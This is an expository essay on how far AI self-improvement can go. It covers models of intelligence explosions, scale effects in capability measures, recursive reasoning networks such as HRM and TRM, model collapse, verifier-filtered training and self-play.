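Thorstad warns against extrapolating from a period of rapid growth, using the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population. The model predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Population had been growing faster and faster, but the growth rate then fell, and in 2026 the population is a little over eight billion.

A simple way to describe such a slowdown is to subtract a damping term that starts small and grows with A. For exponential growth, this gives the logistic equation

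dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

which levels off at K. Suppose k is 1, K is 1,000 and A starts at 1. At t = 5, A is 129, compared with 148 without damping, and rough measurements might not reveal the difference. At t = 10 it is 957 instead of 22,026. Ord applies the same idea to growth faster than exponential, which levels off at whatever point the damping catches up with the growth.

Self-improvement could stop at very different levels. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system. The next is the best that any design could do with the available matter and energy. Current kinds of chip or algorithm may have much lower limits, and a system may lack the data it needs to learn certain skills. A flaw in the system that started the process could also stall growth before it reaches any of these limits.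 An intelligence explosion might therefore end far below the limits of physics, and two explosions might end at different levels.

Physical limits already affect chips. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Even so, Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be close to what physics allows.

Ord describes an intelligence explosion in several phases, assuming both a ceiling on capability and a shortest possible generation time. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and finally slows as capability nears the ceiling. Ord finds this sequence plausible but does not forecast how long each phase would last.

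Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how the feedback itself can grow and then fade. The model uses a number like the one that tells epidemiologists whether an outbreak will spread:

R = (boost that a small gain gives to later research) / (rate at which further progress gets harder).

The effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if R is below 1. In Jones's equation, with capability measured on a logarithmic scale, R equals λ/β at every level. Burtsev instead assumes a frontier, a level that current methods can approach but not pass, and progress gets harder without limit as capability nears it.

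Capability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the frontier. In Burtsev's standard setting, progress gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − x). If the boost has a constant value of 4, then R = 2(1 − x). R is 2 at the start, 1 halfway to the frontier and 0.4 at x = 0.8. Improvements therefore amplify one another only until the halfway point, although capability keeps rising after that. A scientific breakthrough could move the frontier and start the process again. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows where the frontier of current AI methods lies.

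In the model, progress can be fast without amplification, that is, while R is below 1, because more money or computing power speeds up research without changing R. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Even with unlimited research effort, the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the length of a development cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every six months.

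Several companies can also reach the threshold together even if none reaches it alone. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains 0.4 from the other's. Together they would have an R of 1.1.

The time experiments take also limits the speed of improvement, as in the example of drug development. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent researcher is more likely to pick the best available hypothesis but otherwise picks at random, and every test takes the same time whoever runs it. If one researcher picks the best hypothesis every time and another does so 10% of the time, the first can be at most ten times as fast. The advantage shrinks when useful hypotheses are common. If half are useful, the second researcher picks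 a useful one 55% of the time, so the first is less than twice as fast.

In Luuk's simulations, even the ideal researcher needed about 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. This limit on speed comes partly from how Luuk defines intelligence, because the model's researchers cannot design a quicker test, learn more from each result or replace an experiment with a calculation, as good scientists do. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

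### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. He cites a survey covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves. For chess and Go, the survey used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1.

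Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten each decade. The same record therefore shows linear progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other. (Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence likewise levels off on one scale and can grow without limit on another.)

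This weakens the evidence from games, but advocates of an intelligence explosion cannot just choose the scale they like. Thorstad notes that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who uses such a scale must also explain why a thousandfold gain on it would matter. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant scale measures how much a system can add to the next round of research.

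Changing the scale also changes the growth exponent r. If A grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of A grows at a constant speed, so on that scale r is 0. Jafari and colleagues claim that their estimates of the exponent do not depend on how one rescales individual test results, but taking logarithms is a rescaling that changes the estimates. It does not change whether growth is singular, because if A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

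They can disagree if one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose a system fails in 10% of its working hours, and this rate falls by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Hours without failure | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line to its maximum, while the time between failures follows the growth equation with r = 2 and has a singularity in year 5. All that happens in that year is that the system stops making mistakes. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that appears only because of how something is measured.

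He applies the point to the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR, based on how long a task takes a skilled person and how reliably an AI system can complete it. The time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, however long they were. But it might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and other systems might solve much harder problems.

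## Systems that refine an answer until it stops changing

A neural network can start from a rough internal state, apply the same calculation to it repeatedly until it stops changing, and then produce an answer from the final state. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so it doesn't become more capable as its answer converges.

### When repetition leads to a single answer

Take the rule f(z) = 0.5z + 1. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and approaches 2 again, because every round halves the distance. Such a rule is a contraction, which means that there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two states a and b,

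|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b|.

For the rule 0.5z + 1, L is 0.5, so the rule is a contraction. The mathematician Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeating it converges to that point from any start. But the fixed point depends only on the rule, so if the correct answer to a question is 3, this rule still converges to 2. Training has to produce a rule whose fixed point is the correct answer.

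*Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Banach's theorem with an older one by L. E. J. Brouwer, which has weaker assumptions and a weaker guarantee. Brouwer's theorem covers any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded region without holes or dents into itself. Such a rule has at least one fixed point, but it may have several, and repetition may not reach any of them. For example, the rule 2/x maps the numbers from 1 to 2 into the same range, but starting from 1 it alternates between 1 and 2 forever. Averaging each new value with the old one, which engineers call damping, stops the cycle and turns the rule into the Babylonian method. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, because averaging a state with itself changes nothing.

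### Training through the solution

An ordinary network passes its input through a stack of different layers. Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead use one block of layers and solve the equation

z = f(z, x),

where x is the input and z is the state. To train such a model, one needs to know how a small change in a weight w would move the solution. Tracing the effect back through every round would require storing every intermediate state. Implicit differentiation needs only the solution itself. Differentiating both sides of the equation and rearranging gives

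dz/dw = (∂f/∂w) / (1 − ∂f/∂z).

Suppose f(z, x) = wz + x, with w at 0.5 and x at 1, so that the solution of z = f(z, x) is 2. Then ∂f/∂w is 2 and ∂f/∂z is 0.5, so dz/dw is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Raising w to 0.51 moves the solution by about 0.04, which matches this derivative. In a real network the state consists of many thousands of numbers, and the division is replaced by inverting a very large matrix.

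A common shortcut replaces the denominator with 1. In the example this gives 2 instead of 4, which is still in the right direction. The shortcut is accurate only if f responds weakly to changes in z, and its justification assumes that the state has reached the fixed point.

### Two small networks that solve puzzles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, used this shortcut to train HRM, a network of 27 million parameters. The state of an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle after a few rounds, so further rounds accomplish nothing, and they designed HRM to avoid this. It has two modules. The low-level module updates several times and approaches an equilibrium, and then the high-level module uses the result to update once. This gives the low-level module a different equilibrium to approach, so its state starts changing again.

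HRM runs the whole procedure up to 16 times, and each run is called a segment. During training, the training program uses the correct answer to adjust the weights after every segment, then continues from the state just reached. This method, called deep supervision, teaches the network to improve whatever draft it has. The network also learns to estimate whether to stop.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM's design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, then the draft once, and runs this sequence three times before each comparison with the correct answer. Training traces the effect of the weights through all seven updates of the last sequence, whereas HRM's one-step shortcut covers only the last two updates. On a set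 of very hard Sudokus, switching back to the shortcut reduced TRM's accuracy from 87.4% to 56.5%.

The two models have also attempted large mazes and Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the first version. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports these scores:

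| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudokus | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The TRM variant that reached 87.4% on Sudokus replaces the attention mechanism with a simpler layer, and it solved none of the mazes.

### What drove the scores

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC tests, evaluated HRM on hidden tasks and then tested how much its components contributed. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The two-module design mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning.

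Repeated refinement mattered much more. A second pass over the answer raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. But even when limited to one pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Much of the benefit therefore came from how refinement changed the weights during training.

HRM also depends heavily on having been trained on the particular tasks in the test. ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks, without the answers it had to produce, and left out 560 other tasks. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% with the full training set. HRM identifies each task by a code and cannot attempt a task whose code was absent from training.

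These results are impressive for such small networks, but far larger general models score much higher. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison already included a system built on xAI's Grok 4 that scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's tests, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

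### Whether HRM reaches a fixed point

The training shortcut assumes that HRM's state has settled. As evidence, Wang and colleagues present a plot in which the state changes less from step to step. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the plot shows a version with seven low-level steps in each of seven cycles, while all the experiments used two steps in each of two cycles. In those experiments, only four updates take place before the shortcut is applied. Even in the plot, the changes are still well above zero at that stage. She also tried solving for the fixed point properly, with software for deep equilibrium models. Training became slower and TRM's results got worse, so convergence does not seem to explain why these networks work.

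Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) keeps an answer once it is correct. On hard Sudokus it did, and they note that Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) had found the same in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. But when Ren and Liu gave HRM nearly finished puzzles, with only one row or one cell blank, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and on some puzzles it never got the single missing digit right.

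They attribute the drift to HRM being trained only on very hard puzzles, which gave it little training in what to do near a solution. When they added a partly solved copy of each puzzle to the training data, the drift disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

HRM can also fail in the opposite way, by settling on a wrong grid, as it does on some puzzles. In one case that Ren and Liu mapped, moving from the false solution towards the true one slightly increases the number of repeated digits before reducing it to zero. The false solution is thus something like a local minimum of that number. Because HRM involves no randomness, running it for longer after its state has settled does not change the answer.

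HRM can sometimes solve a puzzle it got wrong if it is given an equivalent version. Swapping the digits throughout a Sudoku, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and so on, produces such a version, which HRM treats as new. Solving nine of these and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data and including ten saved versions of the model in the vote raised it to 96.9%. The large gain suggests that HRM's weights could already produce most of the solutions, but that a single run often settled too early.

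Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly, but on a single hard puzzle the error usually stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, instead describe HRM as refining a solution step by step, partly because the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 segments. That average is compatible with either view. Suppose 16 puzzles have 32 wrong cells each, and HRM solves one puzzle in each segment. The average falls by two cells per segment, although no puzzle improves gradually.

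Rodrigues and Kang also froze the high-level state partway through the computation. Freezing it after the first segment reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, and freezing it later reduced the share by less, so the later segments contribute something. In mazes, however, the route was mostly complete after the first update.

### A settled answer from an unsettled state

The *Fixed-Point Reasoning Model*, or FPRM, stops when its state has nearly converged. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues built it with a single loop and 7 million parameters (*Fixed-Point Reasoners*, 2026). It stops when another round would change the state by less than a set fraction, 10% in their Sudoku tests, so hard puzzles get more rounds than easy ones. On some inputs, the state circled a fixed point without approaching it. Movahedi and colleagues prove that enough damping stops this kind of circling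 near the fixed point, and they built damping into the loop. FPRM solved 94.2% of the hard Sudokus.

Daulbaev and colleagues ran the released model on 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 89% of them without ever stopping at a fixed point. Another round would typically have changed the state by about 3%, and always by at least 0.1%. When they let the model continue on one puzzle, the changes stayed at around 1%.

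The answers can still be right because the model prints only the highest-scoring digit in each cell. If the score for 7 keeps swinging between 0.80 and 0.85 while every other digit stays below 0.1, the printed answer never changes. An answer can therefore be stable while the model's internal state keeps changing, which also makes the dispute over HRM easier to follow.

In Daulbaev and colleagues' own model, the state is the prediction itself, a set of probabilities for each cell. Every update produces another valid set of probabilities, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. This is true for any weights, so even an untrained network has a fixed point, though it would be a worthless grid. To make the loop settle on the correct grid, they trained the network with runs of widely varying length, which penalises it for reaching the solution and then leaving it.

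The model solved 95.1% of the Sudokus and 92.0% of the mazes. On one closely examined Sudoku, the changes between steps shrank to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. On a few Sudokus, however, the model settled on a wrong grid. A program could detect this immediately by checking the rows, columns and boxes, but the loop doesn't include that check.

### Whether more rounds keep helping

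Within one run, extra rounds help until the answer settles. When Movahedi and colleagues ran FPRM beyond its training depth, its accuracy on Sudokus kept rising, then levelled off. Most of the gain came before half the puzzles had met the stopping condition. Training with more rounds also helps only up to a point. When Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the number of updates between comparisons with the correct answer, TRM's accuracy peaked at 87.4%, then fell to about 85%. HRM's accuracy peaked at 62.3% and had fallen to 57.5% at twice the depth at which it peaked.

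Some problems do need more rounds as they get longer. In one test, the network reads a list of shuffles of five objects and must track their order. After training on lists of 32 shuffles, FPRM got 98.8% right on lists of 128, using more rounds for the longer lists. Its weights did not change, just as the school method of multiplication stays the same for longer numbers but takes more steps.

Language models can use the same kind of loop. Jonas Geiping and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs one block of layers repeatedly before choosing each word fragment. For many fragments, the internal state settled at a fixed point. For others, including some numbers in arithmetic questions, it circled, and for a few it kept drifting in one direction. Harder questions kept benefiting from extra rounds for longer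 than easy ones did, but these gains also levelled off. Circling or drifting is not necessarily a fault, because the model may use it for tasks such as keeping count.

Daulbaev and colleagues also trained a language model with 201 million parameters. After 24 rounds, it scored higher than the smallest version of GPT-2 on four multiple-choice tests. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result shows only that their method can work for language.

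### Revising text

A language model can also revise its answer in words. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues point out that it stops improving answers after a few rounds. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that revising without outside feedback could make reasoning worse. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

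A simple contraction shows how the same habit of revision can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. If a is the share of right answers, the next share is

0.95a + 0.20(1 − a).

The fixed point is 80% accuracy. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and then 69%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then 86%. If a reliable test prevents the model from changing right answers, the fixed point rises to 100%, provided that the model has some chance of fixing every error. In practice the model can't fix some errors, so accuracy levels off below 100%.

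Newer models showed much the same pattern in *RefineBench* (2025), a test by Young-Jun Lee, Seungone Kim and colleagues with 1,000 problems from 11 fields. When the models revised on their own, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points over all the rounds and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told models which items on a marking checklist they had missed, the strongest came close to full marks within five rounds. However, the checklist gives away part of the answer, and the models of 2026 may revise better without help.

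External signals also help only if the model can act on them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models often failed to correct an error even when told where it was. Still, Chen and colleagues find that almost every new system in their survey uses some outside check when revising, such as running the code or looking up a fact. Revision without outside checks is still somewhat useful when the requirement is explicit and easy to check, such as a word limit.

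Revision can improve a text in some respects without making it more accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent. It also made each draft more like the revising model's own writing. A translation that has stopped changing may therefore match the model's style and still contain the draft's mistakes.

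## Models trained on their own output

A language model's weights stay the same when it revises an essay, so a bad revision affects only that essay. Each round of training on its own output changes the weights, and therefore how the model handles every later task. The improvement operator then acts on the model itself, whose capability can rise, level off or fall.

### Perfect copies and imperfect ones

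Suppose a model produces texts with distribution Q, and developers use an unlimited supply of them to train a successor with distribution R. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q ‖ R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the texts and D, which also appears in the formula for free energy, measures the gap between the two distributions. Training cannot change H(Q), and D falls to its minimum of zero when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, concludes that pure self-imitation has no built-in direction of improvement.

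A model might use the weather station's probabilities of one half for sun, one quarter for cloud, and one eighth each for rain and snow. If it actually snows one day in twenty, exact copies of the model will keep predicting snow one day in eight, because nothing in their training data shows the error.

Every distribution is therefore a fixed point of exact self-training, however good or bad it is. But none of these fixed points is stable. If training happens to raise the share of snow to 20%, the next generation copies the 20% rather than returning to the old figure.

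Such accidents are unavoidable, because real training sets are finite. Let each generation learn from N texts drawn from the previous model, and suppose that it reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. A simple measure of diversity, V, is the chance that two outputs differ. Drawing two outputs from the new model amounts to picking twice from the N texts, with replacement. With probability 1/N both picks land on the same text and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old model. On average, then,

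V(next) = (1 − 1/N) V(now).

If N is 100, each generation keeps on average 99% of the previous generation's diversity, so about 37% of the original is left after 100 generations. For the weather model, the chance that two reports differ falls from 0.66 to 0.24 over those 100 generations. Larger samples slow the loss, and with a million texts per generation, diversity takes almost 700,000 generations to halve.

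Rare outputs disappear first. Something the model produces once in a thousand times has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, no later generation of the model can produce it. With a fixed sample size, the process ends with a model that always produces the same output. Each output's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so the weather model has a one in two chance of eventually predicting only sun and a one in eight chance of eventually predicting only snow.

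### Model collapse

This last result comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term model collapse for the process in which models pollute the training data of their successors. A model first loses rare cases (early collapse), then converges to a distribution that looks little like the original, usually with much less variety (late collapse). The main cause is finite samples, but a network's inability to represent the true distribution and training's failure to find the best fit can also contribute.

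Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first trained it on real Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. (A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it had 34 equally likely options.) The model then generated a continuation of every passage in the training set. They trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. When the training data included none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's data, performance got only slightly worse.

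The models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but later models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated. Part of the narrowing toward likely text may come from the researchers' use of beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, whereas the formula for V assumes random draws.

New text on the web adds to the old text without replacing it, so the result may not support the common warning that AI text online would ruin later models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what difference this makes by training series of language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models' loss on the original kind of story rose. When the researchers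 kept the originals and every later batch, the loss stayed level or fell.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, where each generation fits a line to noisy data and then generates new data from that line. In the table, the first model's error counts as 1.

| Data used to train generation n | Error after 100 generations | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100 | No limit |
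| Only the latest model's output, but n times as much | About 5.2 | No limit |
| The original data and all output so far | About 1.63 | Below 1.65 |

In the last case, generation n's data make up 1/n of the total, so their noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. In the middle case, each generation adds 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

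Keeping the old data prevents collapse here but doesn't improve the model, since the error converges to about 64% above where it started. The method worked less well outside language. In a model that generated faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Researchers still disagree about the remedy. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed with synthetic data, and another paper arguing that accumulating data only delays it. They disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only if the error grows without limit, while others apply it to any lasting loss. Researchers disagree less about training on synthetic data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says this makes collapse inevitable, and that a large enough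 share of real data is critical for stability.

### How much outside data is enough

In the first version of his paper, Zenil made the stronger claim that a system must degenerate if its share of outside data shrinks towards zero, as it would if the system became increasingly autonomous. Zenil and two co-authors correct this claim in the current version, which also contains the test of 26 checkpoints against Solomonoff's predictor.

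Let P be the true distribution and α the share of each generation's target that comes from P. If the model can represent any mixture exactly,

Q(next) = αP + (1 − α)Q(now).

Each generation multiplies the difference between Q and P by 1 − α, so the difference that remains is the original multiplied by the product of these factors. If the share α stays at 10%, about 35% of the original difference remains after ten generations and about 0.5% after fifty.

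The outside share can also shrink toward zero and still remove the whole error, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose successive generations use outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They then keep 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on of the previous generation's error. Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, so 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it continues to fall toward zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error falls to zero only if the shares add up to infinity, as they do in the first case but not in the second.

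Finite samples add new errors while the outside data remove old ones. In the same model, it is enough if the sample size N also grows so fast that the number of outside examples, N times α, increases without limit. If the outside share α is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, samples of 4, 9, 16 and so on would be large enough.

The formula for the product of shares is a best case, because real networks cannot represent every mixture exactly and so add further errors. If each round adds a fixed error δ and removes a fraction α of the accumulated error, the total settles at δ/α. With a 10% share of fresh data, this is ten times the error of a single round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image-style generators that received fresh data in every round. When the share was 10%, errors kept building up, and the model's distribution progressively spread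 out instead of narrowing.

Even in the best case, the process converges to P. If the outside data are human writing, the limit is a perfect imitation of human writing, and a system needs another kind of correction to go beyond it. Zenil and his co-authors point out that outside information need not be text. A failed experiment or a proof checker can correct a model even when the model generated nearly all of its training data.

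### Learning from what passes a test

Developers usually get improvement by adding a filter. The model generates many answers, a verifier rejects some, and developers train the next model on the rest. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After one round, 43% of the accepted answers are right. If each new model is right as often as the answers it was trained on, and the verifier stays the same, the share rises to 69% in the second round and 87% in the third, and continues towards 100%.

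When a model is repeatedly trained on the answers a verifier accepts, the process converges on each question to whichever of the model's answers the verifier accepts at the highest rate. A verifier that makes many errors can therefore still lead to the right answer, as long as it accepts no wrong answer at a higher rate. But suppose the right answer and a popular mistake are equally common at first, and the verifier accepts the right answer 80% of the time and the mistake 90% of the time. After twenty rounds, the mistake is about ten times as common as the right answer.

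Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved that a linear regression model trained over many rounds on its own verified output converges to the verifier's estimate of the true line. The verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to that estimate, which may be slightly wrong. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint.

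For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier estimates it as 11, and the model starts at 8. Filtered training moves the model towards 11, so it improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse. A model that starts at 14 improves until it reaches 11 and then stops. Training brings the model to the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

Yi and colleagues also saw the early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When a verifier removed poor images, the digits became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the collection, but they degenerated without a verifier. The gain came from the verifier's choices, which carried information about digits that the generator did not have.

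### Sharpening what the model already holds

A model can also act as its own verifier if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. People have a similar gap, since they can check a completed Sudoku much faster than they can solve it. As training improves the model's ability to produce answers, that ability may catch up with its ability to judge them, and further filtering would then no longer improve the model.

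In a 2025 paper, Audrey Huang and colleagues describe this kind of self-improvement as "sharpening", which concentrates probability on good answers the model could already give. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 40% of the time and each of ten other answers 6% of the time. A majority vote over many attempts nearly always picks the first answer, and training on the result teaches the model to give that answer in a single attempt. If the answer is right, the model's accuracy on the question rises from 40% to almost 100%.

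If the model's most common answer is wrong and one of the other ten is right, sharpening removes the right answer. Before sharpening, the model had a 39% chance of finding it at least once in eight attempts, and afterwards it has almost none. Sharpening has nothing left to change once the model gives its most common answer every time, and it can make the model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. Comparing success on one attempt with success on at least one of several attempts is a rough test of whether the model has become more reliable or can solve new problems.

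### Self-play without human answers

In 2025 several groups tried to do without human questions as well as human answers. In Absolute Zero, a model invents small programming problems and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the programs to establish the right answers. R-Zero instead uses two copies of a language model, a questioner and a solver. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree on its most frequent answer, the questioner earns

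1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, which should keep the questions difficult but solvable. The solver then earns a reward for giving the most frequent answer.

R-Zero uses the solver's own majority vote as its evaluator, but the questioner searches for questions on which the solver is unsure, where that vote is least reliable. R-Diverse, a successor from 2026, is designed to keep the questions more varied.

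Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran these methods on two versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with a method of their own called ATRI. These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.5% | 52.7% |
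| R-Zero | 48.9% | 54.7% |
| R-Diverse | 52.6% | 56.5% |
| ATRI | 53.6% | 58.9% |

The gains are modest and vary from test to test. With R-Zero, the smaller model's average score rose by more than six points, but its score on AIME 2025, a difficult math competition, fell from 6.4% to 4.1%.

The gains also stop early. Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with the smaller model and tested the model on 500 problems from a single collection, with eight attempts at each. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the official one, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

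| Round | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy rose by about 0.7 points in each of rounds 3 and 4, then fell by an average of 1.3 points a round and ended far below its round 2 level. Sharpening alone would raise the first column of percentages and leave the second unchanged or lower. Both columns rose between rounds 2 and 4, but the second rose by only 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, which is weak evidence that the model learned to solve anything new. Both fell after round 4, as one would expect if the solver was losing variety and growing more confident in wrong answers.

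Wang and colleagues followed six methods for 15 rounds, and all six showed the same rise, plateau and decline. One of them, Absolute Zero, gets its answers by running programs, so a reliable check on answers does not by itself stop the questions from becoming repetitive. The models were small, however, and the figures come from one preprint that proposes a fix for the decline.

The remedy is to detect when rounds stop adding anything new, and end training there. After each round, a small language model learns to predict that round's questions and answers. The "learnable information gain" of the next round is the number of extra bits per word fragment the small model needs to encode the new material. In the R-Zero run, this gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, stopping when the gain stayed low gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with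 39.0% without the rule.

The measure resembles Schmidhuber's compression progress, but it can miss a loss of variety. Suppose one round consists of two questions in equal numbers, so that each takes 1 bit to encode. If the next round contains only the first question, that question still takes 1 bit, and the measured gain is zero even though the second question has disappeared. A gain of zero can therefore mean either that the process has settled or that it is narrowing. Both are reasons to stop, and new material from outside can start the process again. When Wang and colleagues added selected outside problems at that point, the smaller model's average on the seven tests rose by another 2.1 points.

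Chen and colleagues find a similar pattern in their survey. They rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and report that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger evaluators.

### Why AlphaZero worked so well

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had already learned chess, Go and shogi through self-play. It started with only the rules, without any human games to learn from, and became stronger than the best existing programs. Its network takes a position and suggests moves. A search then explores where those moves lead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

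In self-play, search reopens the generation–verification gap after every round, because looking ahead with a better network gives better results than with the old one. The rules determine who has won, and no change to the network can alter them. As Zenil and his co-authors point out, such a process still receives a signal from outside, even though it generates nearly all its own data. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games at a useful level of difficulty.

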